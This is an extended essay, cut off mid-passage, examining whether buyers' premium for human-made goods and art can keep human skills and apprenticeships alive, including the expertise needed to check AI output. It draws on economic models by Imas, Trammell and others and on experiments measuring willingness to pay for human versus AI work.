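# Can demand for human-made work keep human skills alive?

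## The question and the five links in the argument

In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the American economist Thorstein Veblen compared a handmade silver spoon worth ten to twenty dollars with a machine-made aluminum one worth ten to twenty cents. He thought the aluminum spoon was usually the better tool. Buyers still valued the silver one more, and would give its beauty as the reason. Veblen then supposed that the owner of a hand-wrought spoon learns it is a machine-made imitation, so good that only a trained eye could tell on close inspection. He estimated that the spoon's usefulness to its owner, including the pleasure of looking at it, would immediately drop by 80 or 90 percent, or more, even though it looked the same as before.

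He had no data for that figure. But the imitation is a better test than the original pair, because silver and aluminum differ in more than workmanship. With the imitation, the object looks the same and only the owner's belief about it changes.

Veblen explained the taste for handwork by status. Hand labor costs more, so small irregularities in a spoon showed that its owner could afford waste, and people mistook their pleasure in the cost for pleasure in the beauty. He noticed that well-bred diners of the 1890s found candlelight softer than gas or electric light, and that nobody would have said so thirty years earlier, when candles were the cheapest light. Nathan Murray and Elisa Tersigni, who retell the story of the spoons in Open Forum's *Of art and artifice*, think he was wrong, because people also value the labor and expertise in a thing for their own sake. The disagreement matters for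 any forecast, because on Veblen's account cheap machine goods create the taste for handwork and still cheaper ones need not hurt it, while on Murray and Tersigni's the taste depends on buyers knowing that somebody took trouble. On either account, the taste collapses when buyers stop believing that a person made the thing by hand.

AI systems now write, draw, compose and program, and many people say they would pay more for the same work from a person. Some economists expect that preference to keep many people employed. If it does, it might also keep human skills alive, including the skills people need to check what AI systems produce. The question is whether demand for human-made work can do both.

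### The basic terms

The *human-provenance premium* is the extra amount buyers pay for a good or service because a person, not a machine, made or performed it. *Will AI turn us all into hipsters and artisans* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes how its columnist started with a cheap chopping board from Ikea and bought the latest one from a local carpenter. If the carpenter's board cost more, the difference was not all premium. The carpenter also offered to help with warping and to re-sand the board later, and a buyer might pay for that service whoever had made the board. The premium is only the part of the price that would disappear if the buyer learned that a machine had made the board and nothing else changed.

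*Willingness to pay* is the highest price a person would give for something. Take a shopper who would go as high as 60 dollars for the carpenter's board and 25 dollars for a factory board that looks the same. Measured this way, the premium is 35 dollars. That does not settle what the shopper buys. If the carpenter charges 55 dollars and the factory 10, the carpenter's board comes in 5 dollars under the shopper's limit and the factory board 15 dollars under, so the shopper goes home with the factory board. Write W for willingness to pay and P for price. A shopper who can afford either board picks the human one only when

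W(human) − W(machine) > P(human) − P(machine),

that is, when the premium is larger than the price gap. So a real and sizeable premium is compatible with no sales at all.

A *skill pipeline* is the sequence of entry, paid practice and supervision by which beginners become experts and replace those who retire. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, contrast novice and experienced nurses. The novice works through checklists of vital signs and medication times, while the experienced nurse notices a change in a patient's breathing or color, often before the monitors register it. A hospital's pipeline is the years of supervised shifts that turn novices into nurses who can teach others.

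*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people learn by doing and watching and cannot fully write down. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. The London Review of Books' *An Example of the Good Life* gives the familiar example of riding a bicycle, which no one can learn just by reading a cyclist's instructions. Polanyi wrote that an apprentice who watches and imitates a master "unconsciously picks up the rules of the art", including rules that the master could not state (quoted in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*). If he is right, manuals cannot fully preserve a skill, and part of it may be lost if a single generation has no apprentices.

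*Expert oversight* means that people who know the field check, correct or reject an AI system's work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervening. In one of its examples, a hospital's AI tool flags possible bleeding in head scans and a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses.

### The optimistic argument

The best-known recent case for optimism comes from the economist Alex Imas, whom Google DeepMind appointed "Director of AGI Economics" in 2026 (AGI is artificial general intelligence). In *What will be scarce?*, Imas argues that as machines make ordinary goods cheap, people in rich countries will move their spending toward what he calls the relational sector, goods and services whose value depends partly on the person providing them. His claim is about spending and jobs. He does not say that those jobs will equip anyone to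 supervise AI, and he writes that the durable jobs "won't be about monitoring AI systems or prompt engineering". The full argument, which continues from his conclusion to the survival of skills and then to oversight of AI, has five links.

1. Buyers pay more for human origin when real money is at stake. Telling a survey that one prefers human work costs nothing. This link needs people who hand over money, or who make bids they may have to honor.

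2. The premium survives as machine work gets cheaper, better and harder to tell apart from human work. Cheaper machine work widens the price gap that the premium has to cover. Better machine work raises the quality a buyer gives up by choosing the human version. The third change brings back Veblen's imitation spoon, now with sellers who have every reason to keep quiet about it. The Irish Times columnist worries that machine-made rivals could undercut or drown out artisans even though customers want what the artisans make.

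3. The revenue supports enough practitioners, meaning people who earn a substantial part of their living from the skill. Total spending matters here, along with how it divides among makers. It also matters who has the money. The same columnist points out that if the gains from automation go to a small group at the top, a large number of people could end up competing to please that group. That would be a market for human work, though perhaps not one that many people could live on.

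4. Those practitioners train successors. Teaching takes hours away from paid work, and customers who pay extra for a master's hand may not pay extra for a beginner's. A fully booked master with no apprentice satisfies the first three links and still takes the skill into retirement.

5. The skills that survive are the ones that oversight of AI needs. There is no obvious reason why they should be. Rousse and Scapini think that AI, for now, puts less direct pressure on the embodied skills of craftspeople than on the knowledge work people do at computers. Buyers may well be fondest of ceramics and live music, while the checking calls for accountants, programmers and radiologists.

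The conclusion holds only if all five links do. A country full of prosperous potters, each with two apprentices, would satisfy the first four links but might still have nobody who could check a contract drafted by an AI system. Someone who gives each link an 80 percent chance of holding, provided the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about 33 percent (0.8 to the fifth power). If any link fails, so does the claim that demand will preserve the skills of oversight. Those skills could still survive, however, because governments, employers or professional bodies could pay for the practice directly.

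Writers on this subject often offer evidence for one link as if it supported the whole argument. Murray and Tersigni start from experiments in which readers gave creative writing lower marks when it was labelled as AI work, and end with the idea of human mental effort becoming a premium good. Readers may still pay for work they mark down, so those experiments do not quite establish even the first link. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* bases its optimism about human work in general on pianists, waiters and craft fairs, which have all survived long after substitutes were invented. These examples are evidence about demand and employment, so they are relevant to the essay's subject, which is employment. But it would be a mistake to take the same pianists as a sign that human expertise will sustain itself.

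### Why checking may require having done the work

The last link matters only if overseers need skills of their own and can't just learn what good output looks like without ever producing any. The classic argument that they do need such skills is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, which discusses process plants and aircraft cockpits. Automation leaves the human operator with two jobs, watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong. Taking over means diagnosing a fault and improvising a response, often in unusual conditions, which requires a working knowledge of the process. Bainbridge argued that such knowledge "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness", and that operators taught it in a classroom without practical exercises will probably not understand or remember much of it. She also reported a concern that the automated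 plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run plants by hand, which later generations of operators could not be expected to have.

The same reasoning applies to office work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and who at some point loses the feel for when a clause is missing but can still sign off on the contracts. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) makes the same point about AI research, calling approval of AI-written output without comprehension "meaningless".

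It is less clear how much first-hand experience an overseer needs. Rousse and Scapini describe an accountant, "Maya", who used ChatGPT to build a revenue dashboard in software she had never learned. She could not have written the code, but she caught its errors, such as totals for a whole fiscal year when she had asked for particular days. She could do this because she had fifteen years of experience in restaurant accounting and could compare the results with her own spreadsheets. She had never done the task she was checking, but without her long experience of related work, she would have had nothing to compare the dashboard with.

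There is also a serious objection to the idea that practice has to come from a paid job. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, agree that people must keep up their ability to check before anyone needs it, because training that begins after an automated checker fails comes too late for the decisions made in the meantime. But they deny that this requires preserving every task through which people used to learn. Simulations, independent diagnosis or purpose-built exercises may do instead, and the test is what learners can do afterward. Bainbridge also recommended simulators, but cautioned that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. To the extent that exercises work, oversight depends less on demand for handmade goods and more on funding for training.

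### Price, employment and skill

People who say that human work "will survive" may mean a high price per item, many jobs, or a living skill. Any one of these can exist without the other two.

A high price for human-made work doesn't show how many people make a living from it. In *Someday we will all be artists*, Imas asks whether anyone would pay $6,500 to see a live performance of an album as good as Taylor Swift's *Midnights* if an AI model had created it. He thinks not, and he is probably right. But the ticket price reflects demand for only one singer. High prices don't even require a living maker, since paintings by dead artists fetch them too. A very high price can be a bad sign, because the last person who knows how to make something can charge more than they could if they had ten competitors.

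A count of jobs shows how many people earn a wage, but not what they can do. Suppose fifty people in a workshop sand, oil and sign chopping boards that a machine has cut. The workshop employs more people than the carpenter does, and with the right label it might charge a premium too. But few of the fifty could make a board from a rough plank. Economists and sociologists call such a loss of skill deskilling when it happens because a machine has taken over the task.

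A skill is alive when some people can do the work to a full standard and beginners are learning it from them. This doesn't require high prices or many jobs. An amateur choir can keep a repertoire going for decades without paying anyone. Amateurs would probably find it harder to keep radiology going, because learners need a steady supply of real patients and someone senior to take responsibility for their mistakes.

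Each outcome also needs its own kind of evidence. Sales records can establish a price, and a labor survey can establish the number of jobs. Finding out whether a skill is alive requires checking the ages of the people who have it, counting the people learning it, and testing what those learners can do without the machine.

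## What economic theory predicts about spending on human-made work

Economists disagree about the future of demand for human work even when they start from the same evidence. Alex Imas expects spending to move toward human-made goods and services as machines improve. Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, thinks spending will probably move away from them in the long run. Both believe that people care who makes some things and that standard models of automation neglect this, but they disagree, mostly about what else there will be to buy.

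### From cheap goods to human services

Imas reasons from what happened to farming. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent do today. Machines made farmers so productive that food became cheap. People could eat only so much, so they spent the money they saved on other things. Farming became a smaller part of the economy while producing more food than ever.

Imas expects AI to cut the prices of commodities, by which he means goods whose value doesn't depend on who made them. The same income will then buy more, which in effect makes people richer, and they will spend more on whatever people want more of as they get richer. He thinks this will largely be the relational sector, in which he includes teachers, nurses, therapists and hotel staff as well as artists.

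The argument depends on *income elasticity*, the percentage by which spending on something rises when income rises by 1 percent and prices stay the same. As people get richer, things with an elasticity above one take a growing share of their budget, and things with an elasticity below one take a shrinking share. Economists call anything above one a luxury, even if it is something as ordinary as a haircut. The main study behind Imas's argument is *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2021). For the average American household, a 2020 draft by Comin and colleagues reports elasticities of 0.37 for farm goods, 0.83 for manufactured goods and 1.20 for services. So a household that spends 10 percent more in total spends about 12 percent more on services and just under 4 percent more on farm goods.

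A second force, *Baumol's cost disease* (after the economist William Baumol), pushes in the same direction. Suppose a worker can make one shirt or give one haircut an hour, so the two cost the same. A household that buys ten shirts and one haircut spends 9 percent of its money on haircuts. Now machines let a worker make ten shirts an hour. Barbers will leave for the shirt factory unless a haircut earns as much as ten shirts, so the price of a haircut rises to that of ten shirts. If the household buys the same things as before, half of its spending now goes on haircuts, although barbers work no faster. The household is also much richer, because it can buy its shirts and haircut with two hours' pay instead of eleven. What it does with the other nine hours' pay depends on income elasticity.

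Imas considers the cost disease good news because spending and jobs grow in the sector that resists automation. Governments and families usually complain about it because it makes schools and hospitals expensive. Haircuts resisted automation because nobody had built a good enough machine, but Imas expects relational work to resist even after such a machine exists, because customers would value the automated version less.

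To explain why richer people would want human involvement in particular, and not just more or better things, Imas borrows an idea from the French critic René Girard, who held that people want things partly because others want them. A desire to have what others lack is hard to satisfy, so people should spend more of their budget on it once their basic needs are met. Imas supports this with his own experiments, in which exclusivity raised the value of human-made art prints more than that of AI-made ones. If exclusivity were the whole explanation, I would call this the weakest step in the argument, since a private beach is also exclusive but doesn't depend on human involvement.

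He also accepts that the *labor share*, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, may fall even as the relational sector expands.

### How far the spending data support him

Imas reports that income effects explain over 75 percent of structural change, the shift of economies from farming to manufacturing to services. That figure comes from a 2019 revision of the working paper by Comin and colleagues, which covers 39 countries since the Second World War. The 2020 draft gives the figure as "over 73%". In that draft, income accounts for 73 percent of the predicted shift between manufacturing and services within countries, and price changes account for the other 27 percent. Income accounts for 98 percent of the shift out of farming.

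These percentages are shares of the change the model predicts, and its predictions for services relative to manufacturing have only 57 percent of the variance of the real data. The split between income and prices also depends on the form of the model. Comin and colleagues point out that the economist Timo Boppart found the two mattered about equally in the United States.

A bigger problem for Imas is that "services" covers far more than the relational sector. It includes phone contracts and bank accounts, which most customers would happily buy from a machine. The study shows that richer people buy more services, but it was not designed to show that they buy more human presence.

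The American consumer expenditure survey offers slightly more direct evidence about spending on human-made work. In 2022 the richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and Imas reports much larger gaps for dining out, entertainment and education. These categories are still broad, and a family can spend a lot on entertainment without paying for any live performance.

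Better evidence comes from *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (Hubmer, 2018). Hubmer traced several hundred goods and services back through their supply chains to find how much of each price ended up as pay, then matched the results to the spending of almost 92,000 American households. Labor's share of spending was 6 to 8 percentage points higher for households at the 90th percentile of income than for those at the 10th, so richer households do buy more human work per dollar. But they never see much of that work, such as a hotel's laundry, and they might not mind if a machine did it.

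Hubmer's paper also finds that economic growth kept shifting demand toward labor-intensive goods, and that until about 1980 this was enough to offset the replacement of workers by machines. Then equipment prices began to fall faster, and the shift in demand was no longer enough. Labor's share of income fell by 5.3 percentage points between 1982 and 2007, though some economists suspect that changes in accounting explain the fall. Imas fairly takes the paper as proof that demand can shift toward human work while the labor share declines. But it also means that the shift he relies on has already failed once to offset the effects of technology.

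### How a mild preference could dominate spending

In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026), Trammell begins with a reason to doubt the standard models' prediction that full automation drives labor's share of income toward zero. The models predict this because machines can do everything people do and vastly outnumber them. But some goods are *human-intrinsic*, meaning they count as the same good only if a person produces them. A concert by human players is an example, however well robots play.

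He imagines a consumer whose satisfaction depends on machine-made goods, K, and human work, L:

u(K, L) = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Each part of the formula rises quickly at first and then levels off. Machine goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work only 1, so the formula hardly favors human work, and the consumer could live quite well without any.

To find out where the money goes, Trammell uses a standard result. Prices settle in proportion to *marginal utility*, the satisfaction from one more unit, because otherwise consumers could gain by buying less of one thing and more of the other. One more unit of machine goods is worth 10e^(−K), and one more unit of human work is worth e^(−L). Hold human work at L = 1, where its price is 0.37, and let machine goods pile up:

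| Machine goods (K) | Price of a machine good | Spending on machine goods | Spending on human work | Human share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.0045 | 0.37 | 99% |

Between the second row and the last, the quantity of machine goods doubles and their price falls by a factor of almost 150, so spending on them falls sharply. Human work takes nearly the whole budget because everything else has become almost free, not because people have come to depend on it. It supplies about 6 percent of the consumer's satisfaction in the last row, down from 9 percent in the first.

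The hours of human work and the number of workers are also the same in every row, even as human work's share of spending rises from 9 to 99 percent. So even a huge rise in spending on human work need not mean more people doing it.

The share of their budget that people spend on human-made work depends on their income. In Trammell's example, a society has five units of machine goods and one unit of human work per person. At the resulting prices, someone with less than 38 percent of the average budget buys no human work, while someone with an enormous budget spends about five-sixths of it on human work. Many standard models rule out this pattern by assuming that rich and poor people divide their budgets in the same proportions.

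### Why Trammell expects the share to fall anyway

Trammell makes a case for human work, but he argues that the world will probably not match his formula. One reason is that other things will be scarce too, such as natural beaches, historical artifacts and patented products. In the United States, mining alone makes up 1.2 percent of the economy, compared with 1.1 percent for arts, entertainment and recreation. Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6 percent of the economy. Another reason is that in contests such as lawsuits and advertising, each side wants more machine services than its rival, however many both already have. Some people may also always have uses for more capital, such as funding philanthropy or buying extra years of life.

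This shows that human work will have competitors for the money that cheap goods free up, but it does not by itself show that human work will lose to them. In the middle case that Trammell considers for contests, contests take a constant share of spending, which would stop the human share from reaching 100 percent but would not push it to zero.

His argument about time is more damaging. A human performance costs the customer an evening as well as a ticket, and the evening becomes more valuable as the alternatives improve. He changes the formula so that L is the fraction of a person's time that goes to human-made experiences, and N is the quality of the machine-made ones:

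u(K, L) = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

Spending all their time on human-made experiences is worth 1 to a person, and spending it all on machine-made ones is worth N(1 − e^(−K)). When machine goods are plentiful, the term in brackets is close to 1, so the machine-made option is worth about N. The person then spends all their time on human-made experiences if N is 0.8, and none if N is 2, even if the human-made ones were free. Trammell gives the example of a passenger who prefers a driverless taxi and would not take a human-driven one at any price.

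The result is all-or-nothing because the formula is simple and assumes that people never get bored. Real people like variety and would probably still spend some evenings at the theater. The argument also applies better to performances than to objects, since eating soup from a handmade bowl takes no longer than eating it from a factory-made one. Trammell replies that objects take up room, so a handcrafted chair takes the place of a more comfortable one, but this is true only if the machine-made chair is in fact more comfortable.

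Trammell's third reason is that machines will make new kinds of things, and the dispute largely depends on it. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000, who might have predicted that once people had enough horses, cheese and yurts, they would spend all their extra money on singers. After a thousand years of growth, singers still get almost none of that extra money, because people invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace.

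In the formula, new inventions raise the ceiling on what machine goods can offer. Trammell writes this as

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where N is now the height of the ceiling. Start with K = 10, N = 10 and L = 1, which gives human work 9 percent of spending, and then multiply machine goods by ten. If nobody invents anything and N stays at 10, the human share rises to 99 percent. If N also rises tenfold, the share falls to 1 percent. It stays at 9 percent if N roughly triples. Imas and Trammell could therefore agree on every feature of human psychology and still make opposite predictions, because they expected different rates of invention.

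Trammell thinks history suggests that new products tend to draw spending away from old ones. Coca-Cola Original made up over half of American soda sales in 1940 and makes up less than a fifth today, even though only its maker could sell it and could choose how much to sell. Being the original did not protect its share, because rivals created so many other drinks. He admits that the same may not be true of people. Audiences spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch stronger computer programs, and perhaps no invention will ever replace a great footballer.

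### The exchange between Imas and Trammell

Imas replies in his essay that Trammell is asking about the labor share in the very long run, whereas the essay is about where spending and jobs go as commodities become cheap. He also points to billionaires, who can already buy any machine-made product and still pay for handmade clothes and personal chefs.

The decline of artisans is an obvious objection to his theory. He argues that buyers gave up handmade goods for lack of money. Most households in the industrial era were poor enough that they chose a cheap shirt or chair, which met the basic need at a fraction of the cost. He calls the decline "one stage in a longer process" and expects demand to return to goods in which the human element matters once commodities are cheap enough and incomes high enough.

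Trammell replied in a comment under the essay that the rich have spent more than the poor on human-intrinsic goods since the Dark Ages, and that people are now hundreds of times richer than they were then, yet "we still spend a share of ~0 on human performers". If rising income were enough to shift spending back to human work, the shift should have started long ago. He thinks Imas confuses getting richer when the available goods stay the same with getting richer when new goods keep appearing. The spending of today's billionaires shows only the effect of the first. In the same way, the spending of a medieval English lord with 40 times the average income would have been a poor guide to how an American on $40,000 spends money in 2026.

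This is a strong reply to the evidence from billionaires and household surveys, which compares people choosing from the same shops in the same year. It is less convincing as a measure of the relational sector, because performers are a small part of it. Imas counts nearly 50 million American jobs in categories such as education, care and hospitality, but that measure is too broad. Families have paid teachers and nurses because no machine could do the work, so we can't tell from those wages how many families would still pay a person once a machine could. Nobody has measured how many jobs would remain in demand for that reason, and the number lies somewhere between almost none and 50 million.

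Imas and Trammell came closer to agreeing in a later conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Imas said ballerinas were the wrong example because most jobs are bundles of tasks. A machine might do all of a doctor's paperwork and diagnosis while patients still paid more to hear the result from a person. He agreed that labor's share of income could fall to zero if new machine-made goods arrive fast enough and human work doesn't produce similar variety. Trammell said his central prediction was that people would continue to neglect human performers, "though it could go either way". Imas complained that economists lack the data to settle the question, and proposed asking customers what they would pay for a service with and without a person doing each task.

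Trammell and Imas also disagreed about people who would rather accumulate capital than spend it. Trammell argued that these people save the most and so end up with most of the wealth, in which case their tastes determine where the money goes. Imas replied that rich industrialists have historically spent their fortunes seeking admiration, but he had no answer to the possibility that a few exceptions could come to own nearly everything.

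Even a correct forecast of the share of spending on human-made work would not settle whether skills survive, because that also depends on how much the economy grows and how much each practitioner earns. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share falls from 5 percent to 1 percent. Total spending on human-made work still doubles. If each practitioner's income also doubles, the money supports as many of them as before. If their incomes grow tenfold along with the economy, as the cost disease suggests they might, it supports only a fifth as many. So a craft could still do well if Trammell is right about the share, and the extra money could go into higher pay for the same few people if Imas is right.

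### Models with a hollow middle

McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, predict a "barbell" distribution of income. The owners of AI infrastructure would collect a growing share, while a small group of people would charge high prices for work that buyers can verify as human. Ordinary knowledge workers in between would lose bargaining power because adequate AI output makes their skills less scarce.

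The barbell describes where value goes, not how many people have jobs. Workers in the middle may keep their positions but lose the pay and standing that came with them. McGurk and Khachaturov warn that the market at the human end may be rich but support few livelihoods. They also expect much of the demand to come from people who have profited from AI, since everyone else will have less to spend as labor's share of income shrinks. Consumers like the poorer one in Trammell's example, who buys no human work, would be common in such an economy.

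Doctors, lawyers and licensed engineers form a group in their scheme that matters especially for oversight. They earn a premium partly because they answer for their mistakes, which the law often requires a human to do. This demand would survive even if clients did not care whether a person had done the work, but only for as long as the rules last, and Trammell regards such rules as transitional.

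McGurk and Khachaturov support the barbell with an argument and a drawing, and they present it as a conditional prediction. They concede that the closest precedent, industrialization, counts against their prediction because it generally did not turn skilled artisans into a premium class. They think AI differs because it also competes in markets where authorship is part of what people buy.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, reach a similar result with a different model. In their market for creative work, buyers care about quality and not about who made the work. Human creators' costs rise with the square of quality. AI output costs very little per unit of quality, but its quality cannot exceed a fixed ceiling. Creators who can do only slightly better than that ceiling would bear the full cost of human work for a slightly higher price, so they do better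 by using AI or quitting. Only creators well above the ceiling keep working by hand. Zhang and Zhang call the resulting gap the "middle-class hollow".

A simulation then follows 50 human creators, three AI models and 1,000 consumers over 200 rounds. The number of active creators falls almost to zero between rounds 40 and 60, because their income drops faster than they can learn new skills. It later settles at nine, or 18 percent of the original number. In a separate calculation of the market before and after AI arrives, the price of human work falls from 2.32 to 2.00, so even the creators who remain charge less.

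The 18 percent figure is not a forecast, because Zhang and Zhang searched for settings under which some creators survive and others do not, and chose their model's settings from the results. The survivors also depend on the model's assumption that the quality of AI's creative work is limited to 65 percent of the human level. If AI passes that limit, nothing in the model protects them, because its buyers have no preference for human-made work. The human workers in McGurk and Khachaturov's model would be safer, as long as buyers can tell which workers are human.

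### The missing apprentices

None of these models includes training. Comin and colleagues let workers move between sectors but don't model how they learn their new jobs. Trammell treats human work, L, as a fixed quantity supplied by people who are already skilled. Imas lists the jobs he expects to last, and McGurk and Khachaturov describe what experienced people could charge, but neither explains where new workers would learn those jobs. Zhang and Zhang come closest, since their simulated creators can slowly acquire new skills and newcomers enter at a set rate, but their simulation doesn't include teaching.

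It makes sense to leave training out when predicting spending, but training matters a great deal to whether a skill survives. In a trade with 1,000 masters who each work for thirty years after qualifying, about 33 retire every year. If an apprenticeship takes six years, the trade needs about 200 apprentices at any time to stay the same size, even if none drops out, and somebody has to pay for their training.

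The hollow middle would make this harder, because beginners usually earn money from decent but not outstanding work, which Zhang and Zhang's buyers get from machines. In their basic model, anyone below the cutoff for human production does best by using AI or leaving the market. The model still has creators in the top segment only because it assigns each creator a skill level at the start, and some start at the top.

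## What experiments show people will pay for handmade goods and human art

Imas and Trammell both assume that people care who made some things. Researchers have run experiments on this since at least 2015. People rate human work more highly and say in surveys that they would pay more for it, but when they have to give up money to get it, the difference has often been too small to detect.

### Ratings and stated intentions

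*The Handmade Effect* (Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer, 2015) reported the first systematic experiments comparing handwork with factory work. In its four studies, people found a product more attractive when they believed it was handmade. Much of the effect came from a feeling that handmade things "contain love". This explanation held up when Fuchs and colleagues controlled for other reasons to like handwork, such as effort, quality and uniqueness.

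But people don't look for love in every purchase. Participants were keener to buy handmade than machine-made gifts for people they loved, but not for more distant recipients. They also paid more for a handmade gift when they wanted to convey love than when they just wanted the best-performing product. These results suggest that handmade goods have a decent market as gifts for loved ones, such as wedding presents, but a poor one where buyers mainly want performance, as with office furniture.

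Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2021) found a similar divide between products that express something about their owner and products that only have to work. People's preference for human over robotic labor was stronger for eyeglass frames, which are part of how the wearer looks, than for lenses, which correct the wearer's sight. The paper's explanation is that people want expressive products to be unique and associate unique products with human makers.

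With AI, researchers can run a cleaner test by showing participants the same story or picture, telling some that a person made it and others that an AI did, and comparing the ratings. As with Veblen's imitation spoon, only beliefs about origin differ. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023) ran such tests soon after the release of ChatGPT and reported the results in *Art-ificial Intelligence*. An AI label didn't meaningfully change readers' opinions of short stories, but it lowered their opinions of emotional first-person poems.

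The evidence has since become more consistent. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) reports the sixteen experiments behind Murray and Tersigni's essay in Open Forum. Readers rated creative writing lower even when they believed that an AI had only helped a person write it. They also found it less authentic, which partly explains the lower ratings. The penalty appeared across kinds of writing and ways of measuring it, and it persisted when the researchers tried several remedies suggested by earlier work.

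Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion*, found that telling participants who had produced a piece of persuasive content raised their ratings of human work but didn't change their ratings of AI work. To benefit from this favoritism, a maker has to convince buyers that a person did the work. If buyers only marked down AI work, its sellers could avoid the penalty by not disclosing that they used AI, and human makers would gain nothing.

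The premium for human-made art may also depend on what is shown alongside it. In *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, Horton, White and Iyengar (2023) found that a human label added value only when people could compare the work with AI-labeled art. Columbia Business School reports that in one of their exercises, people valued AI-labeled art 62 percent less. If this comparison makes human art look special, the spread of AI art could raise its standing. But the bias against AI also applied when a human artist had used it only as an aid, so artists who adopt AI tools might not benefit.

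People's reports of their own tastes can also be unreliable. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), thousands of people looked at the same 50 pictures and could not reliably tell which ones an AI had made. People who chose a picture as their favorite were 5 to 38 percentage points more likely than other viewers to think it was human-made, depending on the picture. The difference was about as large whether a person or an AI had made the picture. People who disliked AI art chose fewer AI pictures, but they were especially likely to think the ones they chose were human-made. Someone can therefore sincerely say they have always preferred human art, even if they have liked AI pictures that they mistook for human work.

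Surveys about payment have the same weakness and some of their own. *Struggle Premium* (Sultana, Islam and colleagues, 2024) reports that 72.9 percent of people would pay more for human-made work. That is 51 of 70 respondents, most of them students and all of them regular consumers of digital creative work. The same part of the questionnaire asked for their opinion on statements such as that AI art lacks emotional depth. The payment question was yes or no, so a person who would pay one extra cent and a person who would pay double could both truthfully answer yes, and neither had to pay anything.

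### How experimenters get honest prices

An *incentivized choice* is one with real consequences, such as a bid that the participant may have to pay. Experimenters need a rule that gives participants a reason to state the highest price they would actually pay. If experimenters simply charged people the price they named, anyone who wanted a bargain would name a lower one.

One such rule is the *second-price auction*, which the economist William Vickrey analyzed in 1961. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a print is worth £5 to Anna and her strongest rival bids £4. If Anna bids £5, she wins and pays £4, which leaves her £1 better off. If she bids £3, she loses the print and misses that £1 gain. If the rival bids £6 instead, Anna loses by bidding £5, but bidding £7 would make her pay £6 for a print worth £5 to her. Her bid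 affects whether she wins but not the price she pays, so she can't gain by bidding more or less than the print is worth to her.

The *Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method* uses a random price in place of a rival's bid. The participant states a maximum price, and a computer then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the maximum, the participant buys at the drawn price. Otherwise there is no sale. The reasoning is the same as in Anna's case.

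Both methods estimate willingness to pay, which is needed to measure the premium for human-made work. They only work if participants understand the rules, so careful experimenters explain why honest bids are best and let people practice first.

### Stories and computer games

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, collected both ratings and real offers from the same people. Their 654 American participants read a short biography of the author Jason Brown, then a story GPT-4 had written in his style about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. Half learned that the story came from ChatGPT, and the rest believed Brown had written it. The story stopped halfway, and to get the ending participants could offer part of a 50-cent bonus or up to six minutes of work transcribing text. The random-price method determined whether they got it.

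The AI label lowered the story's ratings by 0.28 standard deviations, so the average reader in the AI group liked it about as much as a reader at the 39th percentile of the other group. Ratings fell most for authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. But the two groups' average offers of money differed by only 0.2 cents, or about 1 percent, their offers of work by less than 2 percent, and their reading times by around 2 percent. All of these differences could easily be due to chance.

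When Abel and Johnson asked afterward, 36.6 percent of participants said they would pay more for human writing. Most of these participants thought human writing was more meaningful, and 64 percent also cared about writers' livelihoods. Their ratings were consistent with this preference, as they rated the story half a standard deviation lower when it carried the AI label. But the label made no clear difference to how much they offered to pay.

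The label may still have had a small effect on how much participants offered. Those who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered about 4.8 cents more for the ending, so a rating drop of 0.28 standard deviations should lower offers by only about 1.3 cents, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. Abel and Johnson can rule out an effect larger than 0.18 standard deviations, or roughly 2 to 3 cents on an average offer of about 18 cents. A premium of perhaps 15 percent is therefore possible, but not one close to the 80 or 90 percent that Veblen guessed for his spoon.

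Participants had also read half of the story before making their offers, and may have wanted to know how it ended. Someone who would never choose a book credited to an AI might still pay a few cents to finish one they had started. Reading times partly address this concern, because participants in the AI group could have skimmed from the first line but hardly did. However, they were somewhat less likely to remember who had said a particular line.

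In *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), participants designed products as well as buying them. The three studies had 1,025 American participants and produced more than 1,600 computer games. Each human designer started with a basic game, such as falling blocks, and had three rounds to improve it by instructing an AI coding agent. For the AI-designed games, a language model wrote one set of instructions for the same agent and could not test the result. Buyers then tried the games and stated the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play each one for at least a minute instead of the basic version.

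In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human ones. Buyers rated games by 180 professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, higher in quality than those by amateurs, but the professionals' games still sold for less than the AI's. Buyers also rated the AI's games as more creative. Before seeing the AI at work, however, amateurs had predicted that buyers would offer 9 cents less for its game than for their own, and professionals had predicted 17 cents less.

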